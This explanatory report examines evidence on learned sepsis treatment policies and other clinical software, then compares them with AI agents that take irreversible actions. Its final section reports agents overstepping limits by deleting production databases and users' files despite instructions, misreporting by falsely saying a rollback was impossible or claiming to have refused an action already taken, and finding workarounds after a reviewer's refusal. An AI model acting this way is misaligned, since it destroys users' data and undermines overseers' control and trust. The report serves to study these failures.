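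Doctors' freedom to depart from the strategy would reduce the contrast further. Suppose 70 percent of patients reached 0.1, early vasopressin lowered their mortality by 5 percentage points, and the strategies led to different care for 80 percent of them. The expected difference in mortality across the whole trial would then be only 2.8 points (5 × 0.7 × 0.8), which the trial could easily miss.

To measure how much treatment actually differed between the groups, the protocol tracks how many patients in each group received vasopressin and how high their doses of other vasopressors went beforehand. If vasopressin use was similar in both groups, the trial would provide little evidence about the drug's timing, although it would still show that hospitals gain little by adopting the lower threshold.

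### A threshold is not the OVISS rule

VASSPR tested whether a fixed lower threshold saves more lives than a fixed higher one. It did not test the OVISS rule, which uses other facts about the patient as well as the norepinephrine dose. Its most influential inputs were the time since shock began, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate.

| Approach | Norepinephrine dose when vasopressin starts |
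|---|---|
| VASSPR, lower threshold | 0.1 |
| VASSPR, higher threshold | 0.4 |
| OVISS rule | median 0.20, middle half of patients from 0.08 to 0.45 |
| Clinicians in the OVISS data | median 0.37, middle half of patients from 0.17 to 0.69 |

The VASSPR figures are planned thresholds, while the OVISS figures are doses at the recommended or actual start. VASSPR's higher threshold is close to the clinicians' median and its lower one is below the OVISS rule's median, so VASSPR is a reasonable test of whether starting earlier is generally better. But a quarter of the starts recommended by the OVISS rule came at doses of 0.08 or less, and another quarter at 0.45 or more, so neither VASSPR strategy closely matches the rule.

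### Competing explanations

Confounding could explain both findings, since randomisation removes it and VASSPR found no benefit. Doctors often add vasopressin when norepinephrine is failing, so patients who start it at a high norepinephrine dose tend to have the worst shock. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, describes data showing higher mortality in patients who started vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses or lactate levels. Rimawi concludes that the severity of sepsis at that point mattered for survival, not the exact timing.

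OVISS adjusted for norepinephrine, lactate and other signs of severity, so any remaining confounding would come from factors those measurements missed. Two falsification tests looked for associations where none should exist and found none that were significant. One compared deaths in odd-numbered and even-numbered hours, which can expose some errors in the analysis. But it would not detect confounding from a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient was recovering, because that would affect deaths in odd and even hours alike.

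Another observational study shows how easily following a rule can appear beneficial. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) covers 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin when norepinephrine reached 0.25. Mortality was 30.6 percent when care followed the protocol and 52.6 percent when it did not. After adjustment, departing from the protocol was associated with about twice the odds of death (odds ratio 2.27, interval 1.08 to 4.85).

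The study's figures imply that about 63 of the 98 patients whose care followed the protocol never received vasopressin because their norepinephrine dose stayed below 0.25. These patients probably had milder shock, and de Nadal warns that confounding by indication cannot be excluded.

Another possible explanation is that early vasopressin helps some patients and harms others, and the OVISS rule tailors treatment accordingly. Suppose early treatment lowers mortality by 3 percentage points in 80 percent of patients and raises it by 12 points in the other 20 percent. A trial of early against late treatment would show no average difference, because 0.8 × 3 = 0.2 × 12. A rule that always chose correctly would still lower mortality by 2.4 points compared with either strategy.

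The slight increase in cardiogenic shock in VASSPR makes harm to some patients plausible. Among patients whose treatment departed from protocol, de Nadal also found atrial fibrillation in 9 of the 19 who started vasopressin early (47.4 percent) and in 5 of the 38 who reached the threshold but did not get it (13.2 percent). These groups are too small to establish an effect.

OVISS contains some evidence that a simple rule is not enough. Kalimouttou and colleagues examined a rule of starting vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock began and found an odds ratio for death of 1.10 (interval 0.94 to 1.30), which fits the later VASSPR result. Three other simple rules were associated with higher mortality than clinicians' actual care, including one that started vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7. But confounding could affect these comparisons as well as the main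 result, because both use the same records and patients who meet such late criteria are very ill.

Tailoring also requires the harms and benefits to offset each other closely. If the OVISS rule is right to start vasopressin in 87 percent of patients, and most of them benefit from starting earlier than usual, the average harm to the remaining patients would have to be several times the average benefit to cancel it. The harm would not need to be as large if many of the 87 percent should start late. A quarter of the recommended starts were at 0.45 or above, but this may not mean that those patients should start late, because some may already have been on high doses when their records began.

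Finally, VASSPR may have missed a modest benefit of earlier vasopressin, such as a few lives saved per hundred patients, because the two strategies led to similar care. This possibility doesn't support the specific OVISS estimate, which would still need to hold up in its own sensitivity analyses.

Confounding is the simplest of these explanations, because it requires neither a hidden group of patients whom early vasopressin harms nor a benefit just too small for the trial to detect. The OVISS result also depends on the reward and the length of the time steps, which makes it more likely that the original association was misleading. VASSPR substantially weakens the case for starting vasopressin earlier in most patients, but the OVISS rule itself remains untested.

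### A direct test of a learned rule

Another trial shows how researchers might carry out that test. *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, the registration of a pilot study at the Cleveland Clinic, describes a plan to randomise about 300 patients through the hospital's electronic record system. The study compares early with standard starts of vasopressin, defined by the patient's norepinephrine dose. Its main aim is to check whether the system can produce two groups that start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses.

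Researchers could use a similar system to randomise patients between a fixed threshold and a learned rule, with a clinician reviewing each recommendation. If the rule reduced mortality from 33 to 28.5 percent, the trial would need about 3,300 patients for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a reduction of 2 percentage points, it would need about 17,000. Using the rule instead of the threshold can affect mortality only among patients whose care it changes, so researchers should first run the rule in shadow mode to find out how many there are.

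## Reports from systems in clinical use

Few hospitals use learned treatment policies in routine care, so most evidence from daily practice comes from other software, such as alerts, fixed dosing algorithms and programs that write prescriptions. These systems can also harm a patient before anyone notices a mistake, but they differ in how much they decide without a person.

| System | Type | Who acts on the output |
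|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert at a Nevada hospital | Alert | Staff, under a hospital protocol |
| Epic sepsis model | Prediction model that triggers alerts | Nurses and doctors |
| Automated insulin delivery | Fixed dosing algorithm | A pump, without approval of each dose |
| Doctronic and Legion Health | Software that renews existing prescriptions | A physician at first, later the software |
| Nolla Derm | Software that writes new acne prescriptions | Physicians at first, later the software |

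None of these systems is known to have learned its treatment rule from patient outcomes by reinforcement learning.

### A sepsis alert for a dialysis patient

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm and near misses involving AI, lists a Nevada case as incident 1374. According to the entry's title, a "purportedly" AI-generated sepsis alert "reportedly" prompted potentially inappropriate intravenous fluid for a dialysis patient. The entry's only source is *AI enters the exam room*, a February 2026 Scientific American article by the journalist Hilke Schellmann.

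Adam Hart, an experienced nurse, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and the hospital's computer system flagged sepsis. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not cope with so much fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

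In this account, the software flagged sepsis but did not recommend fluid. The instruction to give fluid came from the hospital's protocol, which the charge nurse applied. An earlier report in the South Florida Times likewise attributes the flag to the computer and the requirement for an immediate, large dose of fluid to the protocol.

The alert may have been correct, since dialysis patients can have sepsis too. If so, a more accurate model would have led to the same order. A check for kidney failure between the alert and the fluid order would have been more useful. The charge nurse's insistence looks like automation bias, although a busy nurse might defend a protocol just as firmly without a computer.

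The story depends on one nurse's recollection of events a few years earlier. The hospital told Scientific American that it could not comment on a specific case, and the article does not name the sepsis product. Nobody can know whether the fluid would have harmed the woman, because she received a different treatment.

### The Epic sepsis model

Much more evidence exists on the sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose records software many American hospitals use. The model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes but does not choose a treatment. Hospitals choose the score that triggers an alert.

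In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model scored 63 percent, compared with the 76 to 83 percent that Epic had reported. The score measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, and random guessing would score 50 percent. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, but only 12 percent of those patients developed sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one case. The alerts also missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis.

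The researchers attribute much of the gap to how Epic defined sepsis during development. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from the clinician's intervention, such as an order for antibiotics, so the model learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened.

A second Michigan study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, tested how far the score depended on this timing. It covered 77,000 adults, and Becker's Hospital Review reports the results:

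| Predictions included | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Before staff ordered a blood culture | 53% |

The model did little better than chance before doctors ordered a blood culture, which they do when they suspect a serious infection. Jenna Wiens, the corresponding author, suspects that some of the data the model uses reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. In that case, a worried doctor orders tests, the tests raise the score, and the doctor receives an alert for sepsis they already suspected. Misaligned time steps cause a similar error in learned sepsis policies.

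Epic replied that studies in clinical settings had linked the model to 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis and to antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Such benefits are possible even if the score predicts sepsis poorly, because an alert may speed up treatment that a doctor is already considering. Testing whether alerts help requires comparing similar patients treated with and without them, not just measuring the score's accuracy.

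The first model's performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

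Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2026 study of 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems, found scores between 0.82 and 0.92. It also found large differences between institutions and many alerts, few of which were correct.

A model with a good score can still raise many false alarms because most patients do not have sepsis. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have it, and a model flags 80 percent of them along with 15 percent of everyone else. It flags 40 patients with sepsis and about 143 without, so 78 percent of the alerts are false. The higher scores also don't show that the new version warns earlier, since the first version scored 87 percent when researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. The 2026 study recommends that hospitals validate the model on their own patients and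 find ways to reduce unnecessary alerts.

### Automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump and an algorithm that sets the dose. The manufacturer designs the algorithm, although some versions adjust their settings to a person's recent insulin use. The sensor takes a reading every five minutes, so the system can change the dose up to 288 times a day. A clinician cannot approve changes that frequent, so the system's safety depends on limits built in beforehand.

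Control-IQ, an algorithm from Tandem Diabetes Care, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It reduces or stops the background supply of insulin if it predicts low glucose, and increases the supply if it predicts high glucose. It can also give a correction dose of only 60 percent of the calculated amount, at most once an hour. Suppose predicted glucose is 14 millimoles per litre, the target is 6, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 2. The full correction is 4 units, so the system gives 2.4, or less if earlier insulin is still working. Giving a partial dose reduces the overdose if the prediction was wrong, and the system can give more an hour later if it was right.

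Control-IQ and Insulet's Omnipod 5 have fallback modes for missing sensor readings. After about 20 minutes without a reading, Control-IQ returns to the background insulin rate that the user has programmed. Omnipod 5 gives the lower of the programmed rate and its own recent automatic rate. Neither simply stops the insulin, because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets none can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within hours. The theoretical models in which a learner can safely do nothing would therefore not apply here.

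Two safety notices from 2025 involved hardware that the algorithm relies on. In August, Tandem warned that faulty speaker wiring in some of its t:slim X2 pumps could trigger an error that stopped insulin delivery. The company had confirmed 700 adverse events and 59 injuries, but no deaths. In November, Abbott warned that about 3 million of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors in the United States could give falsely low glucose readings for long periods. It had received reports worldwide of 736 serious adverse events and of seven deaths that might be connected with the fault.

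Many people with these sensors decide their own insulin doses, but some automated pumps also use Libre 3 Plus readings. A pump that receives a falsely low reading will reduce insulin when the person may need more. A dose cap cannot prevent this because it only protects against too much insulin. The fallback mode may not start either, because it responds to missing readings rather than wrong ones.

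### Staged release in Utah

Utah is testing software that prescribes drugs, under agreements that temporarily relax particular state rules for one company and one product. The Utah Office of AI Policy is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do great harm or if the harm would be hard to undo, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The prescribing pilots have so far excluded emergency care, unstable patients and controlled substances.

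In the first pilot, the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still approving every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives Doctronic's results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91 percent. The company also reports that either the first or a second physician approved 97 percent. The 97 percent figure makes the software look better than it should, because the second physician reviewed only cases the first had not approved. Approving half of those cases at random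 would still have raised the figure from 91 to 95.5 percent. When the software declined to renew, reviewing physicians considered 31 percent of its decisions too cautious.

After about three months, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had used a published rating framework to analyze disagreements between its software and physicians, and had given the office the analysis. The reported cases were rated as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

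In October 2026, Utah went further and allowed software to write initial prescriptions. As Bruce reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), Nolla Health's app can prescribe acne treatments, with physicians reviewing its work in three stages. The app can choose only from approved creams and other treatments applied to the skin. It must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

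ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the company's plan:

| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or referral |

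The state's description matches this plan, but press reports differ from it on the third stage. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review both describe weekly samples. The ASCO article also mentions one approving physician in the first stage and daily reviews in the second.

To advance to the next stage, the company must meet safety targets, including 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval. A severe adverse event at any stage must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and physicians then resume reviewing every prescription. The decision to reduce physician review can therefore be reversed, even if the harm to the first patient is permanent.

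### The chance of seeing a rare harm

Suppose a treatment seriously harms 1 patient in 1,000, and cases are independent. The chance of at least one such harm among n patients is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The table also shows the highest rate of harm that would still be plausible if none occurred, using a one-sided 95 percent bound.

| Patients | Chance of at least one harm | Highest plausible rate if none occurs |
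|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| 250 | 22% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

A system that causes a serious adverse event in 1 patient in 1,000 would have about a 90 percent chance of treating 100 patients without one, and a 61 percent chance of treating 500 without one. If the 500 patients in Nolla's second stage do not include the first 100, the chance of seeing at least one such event across both stages is 45 percent.

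These figures assume that someone recognises every harm. If patients or physicians recognise only half, the chance of detection among 500 patients falls to 22 percent. A harm that takes six months to develop could also easily go undetected in the first two stages, which the company says will last at least four and eight weeks respectively. In the third stage, random sampling is weak protection against rare harms. With a tenth of prescriptions under review, the software would have to issue about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance that the sample contained a harm of this kind. The requirement to review every reported side effect matters much more, but it depends on patients reporting them.

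Utah has set higher requirements for Legion Health's software, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that the software must reach more than 98 percent agreement over 250 cases and then 99 percent over the next 1,000. A harm that occurs in 1 of 1,000 cases on average would have a 71 percent chance of appearing at least once in the 1,250 cases.

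Doctronic originally had to complete 250 prescriptions in total before the second phase. Its revised agreement requires 250 in each group of drugs, which prevents a good record with one group from counting as evidence for another. The revision also removed two drugs from its list, including flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

Small early stages are still useful for finding common errors. If the software made a dangerous mistake in 1 patient in 20, the chance of it making at least one such mistake in the first 100 patients would be more than 99 percent. Because physicians check those prescriptions before patients get them, the test could reveal the mistake without harming anyone. Acne is also a sensible place to start, since patients can usually stop using a cream that irritates their skin.

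### FDA rules on decision support and model changes

A federal law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
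- It supports a health professional's decisions by providing recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a medical device. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 and now does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

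That change would probably not help many sepsis policies, because doctors can often defend several combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The fourth condition is a larger obstacle. A list of Q-values does not explain why one dose is better, and a doctor treating shock has little time to investigate.

The exemption covers advice to professionals, so it does not obviously apply to an app that prescribes directly to patients. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that states can waive their own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Doctronic's pilot. Utah's agreements leave federal law unchanged, so a decision not to intervene now would not settle whether the software needs approval.

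Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out in advance how a device maker may update a model after approval. According to the agency's guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their expected benefits and risks. A company could, for example, get permission to retrain a sepsis alert every six months and release each new version if it misses no more cases than the old one. A significant change outside the plan usually requires a new application.

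Such a plan for updating a learned treatment policy would be only as reliable as the test it uses to approve updates. If that test were off-policy evaluation on hospital records, confounding could let a harmful update pass.

### What incident reports cannot show

An incident report can establish that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. The 700 adverse events from Tandem's speaker fault would be a rate of 7 percent if 10,000 pumps were in use, or 0.2 percent if 350,000 were. Even with the right number of pumps, the calculation would leave out failures that nobody reported and might include events with another cause. A product may also appear more dangerous because its manufacturer makes reporting easy. The FDA cautions against using its database of device reports to calculate rates.

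Some harms go unreported because nobody notices anything unusual. When a sepsis model fails to flag a patient, there is no alert for a nurse to question, and staff may attribute the late diagnosis to a difficult case. Treatment policies for very sick patients have the same problem on a larger scale. If a policy raised mortality from 33 to 35 percent among 1,000 patients in septic shock, 350 would die instead of 330, and nothing would distinguish the 20 extra deaths from the rest. A rule that stops the system after one serious adverse event, as in the acne pilot, would be useless here because hundreds of patients would die even under good care.

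Reports also contain little information about what would have happened without the software. A wrong renewal may be reported as an incident, but a case in which a patient goes without a drug because no doctor was available usually is not. Doctronic's founders argue that their service prevents such gaps in treatment. To test this, Utah would have to compare the service's users with similar patients who renew their prescriptions in the ordinary way. Measuring how often the software agrees with physicians would not replace that comparison.

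A hospital can sometimes compare new software with its existing system by running both at once. UC Davis Health did this with BioButton, a chest sensor that sends alerts about changes in vital signs. Scientific American reports that the hospital decided against adopting it after a pilot of about a year, because the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, said staff noticed the sickest patients' problems much faster than the device did.

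## What carries over to AI agents that take irreversible actions

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools for actions such as running commands, editing files or sending emails. Like a sepsis policy, it takes a series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. It can also destroy things that nobody can replace. But software differs from intensive care in ways that make some clinical lessons weaker and others more urgent.

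### Three cases of deleted data

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out. According to Fortune (2025), this happened during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The freeze evidently did not block the agent's commands. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes.

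In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone asked for them. During a routine task in a test environment, it had a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway.

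The agent could delete the data because it found an access token in an unrelated file, according to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also be used to delete live data. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the backups on the volume disappeared too.

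In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable, although Railway keeps further copies offsite in case of disaster. Railway recovered all the data and extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion.

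In July 2026 several people reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. The investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a cleanup task, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that the model tried to change the setting that records where the home directory is to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Such deletions were most common when users had given the model full access to their computers without a *sandbox*, a restricted area that keeps an agent from reaching anything else.

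| Case | What the agent could do | Missing safeguard | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Change the live database during development work | Separate databases for development and live use | Lemkin recovered the data |
| PocketOS | Delete any storage in the account | A token with narrower powers and a delay before deletion | Railway recovered all the data |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Run any command on the user's computer | A sandbox or automatic review | At least one user restored files from backups |

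In the first two cases, people wrongly believed at first that the loss was permanent. Other losses may be permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season, so the show could not air. Like medical incident reports, these accounts don't show how common such failures are.

### When a digital action is reversible

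Nobody can return a patient to the state before a dose, but an engineer can often restore a database exactly. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for this:

- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- Whoever took the action can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

PocketOS met the first condition but not the second, because only Railway could access the offsite copies. An email to a customer stops meeting the third condition as soon as the customer reads it.

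Restoring a saved copy can also do harm. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, another writer then changed it, and restoring the agent's saved copy erased the other writer's work. Merging the two versions kept both sets of changes if they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes unresolved. The sepsis patient who received two litres of fluid in the morning presents a similar problem, because the situation has changed by the time anyone corrects the first decision.

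*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's *context* (the text it is working from) from the state of the outside world. A developer can always roll back the context, but only some of the changes to the world. Restarting an agent after a mistake may therefore leave it with no record of an email it has already sent.

### Actions missing from the logs

Hospital records contain little evidence about treatments that doctors rarely gave, and an agent's logs contain little about actions it rarely took. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers ran. Anthropic's model Claude classified only 0.8 percent of these actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Even logs of thousands of routine emails would provide little evidence about when an agent would delete a database.

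Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools available to agents. Of these, 333 only read data, and they put 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible class. These are draft ratings of what the tools can do, not counts of what agents did with them. Even a small chance of an irreversible action adds up over a long task. If each action independently had a 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of taking at least one irreversible action.

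Testing a new rule on old logs has the same problem as off-policy evaluation. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs to count how often a rule for asking permission would have interrupted the agent. A real agent might have acted differently after a refusal, but the recorded run continues unchanged.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by testing a new agent on a copy of a past situation, which is impossible with a patient. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes giving GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the openings of real coding sessions to continue, while another model with access to a copy of the code simulated the tools' responses. GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' actual use of the model.

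None of the estimates for learned sepsis policies has passed a comparable check. When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it still did slightly better than chance, choosing OpenAI's simulated session 42 percent of the time. OpenAI also judged only the next turn after each opening, so the method could miss problems that build up over many turns.

### Tests with the same flaw

An evaluation cannot detect a flaw that it shares with a policy's training data. The insulin policies that were trained and tested on four-hour averages had this problem. A similar flaw affects tau-bench, a widely used test in which agents handle customers' retail orders. One of its tools looks up customers by name and zip code and returns only the first match. No two customers in the relevant tasks share both a name and a zip code, so the tool always seems to work.

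In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 of the tasks. They then ran 13 agents with different versions of the lookup tool. In the results below, the simulated customer could give a street address if the agent asked.

| What the lookup tool returned | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
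|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching customer (original test) | – | – | 66.0% |
| The first match, which was the wrong customer | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| Both customers | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Both customers, with streets partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| One customer, after checking the street | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

More careful agents alone would not have solved the problem. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent can't look up anything that distinguishes one matching record from two, it is equally likely in both cases to act before asking a question. As in the example of the untried treatment that either cures or kills, the proof relies on the idea that identical evidence produces identical behaviour. A tool that asked for the missing information did help.

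Researchers can find such a flaw more easily in an AI agent than in medicine. Zhao and colleagues could plant a second customer and see which account had changed, but nobody can add a hidden cause of death to real patients and compare the estimate with a known answer.

Even so, a test covers only the errors its designers thought of. OpenAI's main test of data destruction measures whether a model overwrites a user's changes to the files it is working on. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. The July deletions had a different cause, confusion over a folder's location. OpenAI states in a later addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

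### What approval rates measure

A policy that often agrees with doctors may still be no better for patients. For agents, the rate comparable to agreement with doctors is how often people approve an agent's proposed actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93 percent of permission requests. Most requests may be sensible, but Anthropic warns that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

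Agreement with past approvals cannot show whether a reviewer is good, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100 percent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system in which a second agent decides whether a coding agent may act outside its sandbox. The reviewer agreed with users on 99.1 percent of the requests they had approved, a figure that Trębacz and colleagues use only to measure convenience. To test safety, they invented cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and the reviewer blocked 90.3 percent of them.

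An agent's results are often easier to check than a treatment's. We can check whether an agent changed the right customer's order without knowing what would have happened otherwise. But judging by one result can be as misleading as the reward in OVISS, the study that produced a learned rule for vasopressin. In the retail test, partly hiding the streets in addresses nearly eliminated changes to the wrong account and kept the task completion rate close to normal. However, agents then asked customers to choose between the two addresses, and revealed the other customer's street name in 64 percent of the conversations where this was possible.

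### Whether agents notice a point of no return

Asking for help made learning safe in theory because the learner could recognise unfamiliar cases. An agent likewise has to notice that an action is risky before it can ask for help. In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave agents 16 kinds of task, such as cancelling a named person's flight reservation, which cannot be undone. When two reservations matched the name, the agent should have asked which one the user meant.

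| What the search showed | 36 earlier agents acted without asking | Three newer models acted without asking |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, the only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others might exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two matches | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

Acting was correct only in the first row. The newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did much better whenever the search results contained a warning. Instructing the earlier agents to do only what the user's words authorised cut the 54 percent figure to 9 percent, but it also made them less willing to act when there was just one reservation. Caution has a similar drawback in pessimistic treatment policies.

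A good test has to measure both how often an agent acts when it should not and how often it fails to act when it should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that an agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 percent of pairs. On average, models were correct on 80.6 percent of the tasks where they should act and 59.1 percent of those where they should not. The test predates the newest models, which may do better.

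The models were no more cautious with tasks that would change something than with requests for information. They correctly held back 58.5 percent of the time on tasks that would change something and 61.8 percent of the time on requests for information. When a user asked to cancel a flight and book another, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. In 115 runs, or 2.6 percent, an agent took the action and then claimed to have refused. This is especially dangerous because the user has no reason to try to reverse the action.

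Models do much better on risks that their developers have named in advance. OpenAI trains its models to ask for confirmation before certain actions on a computer, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 out of 1 for financial transactions and 0.99 for high-stakes messages. These tests differ from AgentAbstain, so the scores are not directly comparable.

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents keep their options open. In 60 invented worlds, an agent could read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Anything it had read became fixed, so reading the wrong record could make the necessary change impossible. Four of the five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, each read such a record in a quarter to three quarters of episodes.

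For three of the four models, a one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them. The fourth model, the older GPT-4o-mini, did not improve. The other three could identify which options they would lose, but did so reliably only with a reminder at each step.

### Stopping an error in time

Clinicians protect patients from a bad recommendation only if they can catch it, and the same is true of people who supervise agents. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, coding agents within OpenAI took 10,000 actions, of which 720 went outside the sandbox and would have required a person's approval under the older system. The automatic reviewer blocked seven. A person would have had to read about 100 requests for each one the reviewer blocked, a much lower yield than the sepsis alerts at Michigan.

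An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, but it still makes mistakes. Anthropic's version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which its agent had done more than the user authorised. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some code does not authorise an agent to overwrite the code's history.

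False alarms do less harm with AI agents than in medicine. When doctors in the simulated ward stopped a safe recommendation, the patient lost any benefit from it. When a coding agent is refused, it can look for another way to do the task, and in OpenAI's example it found one after four of the seven refusals.

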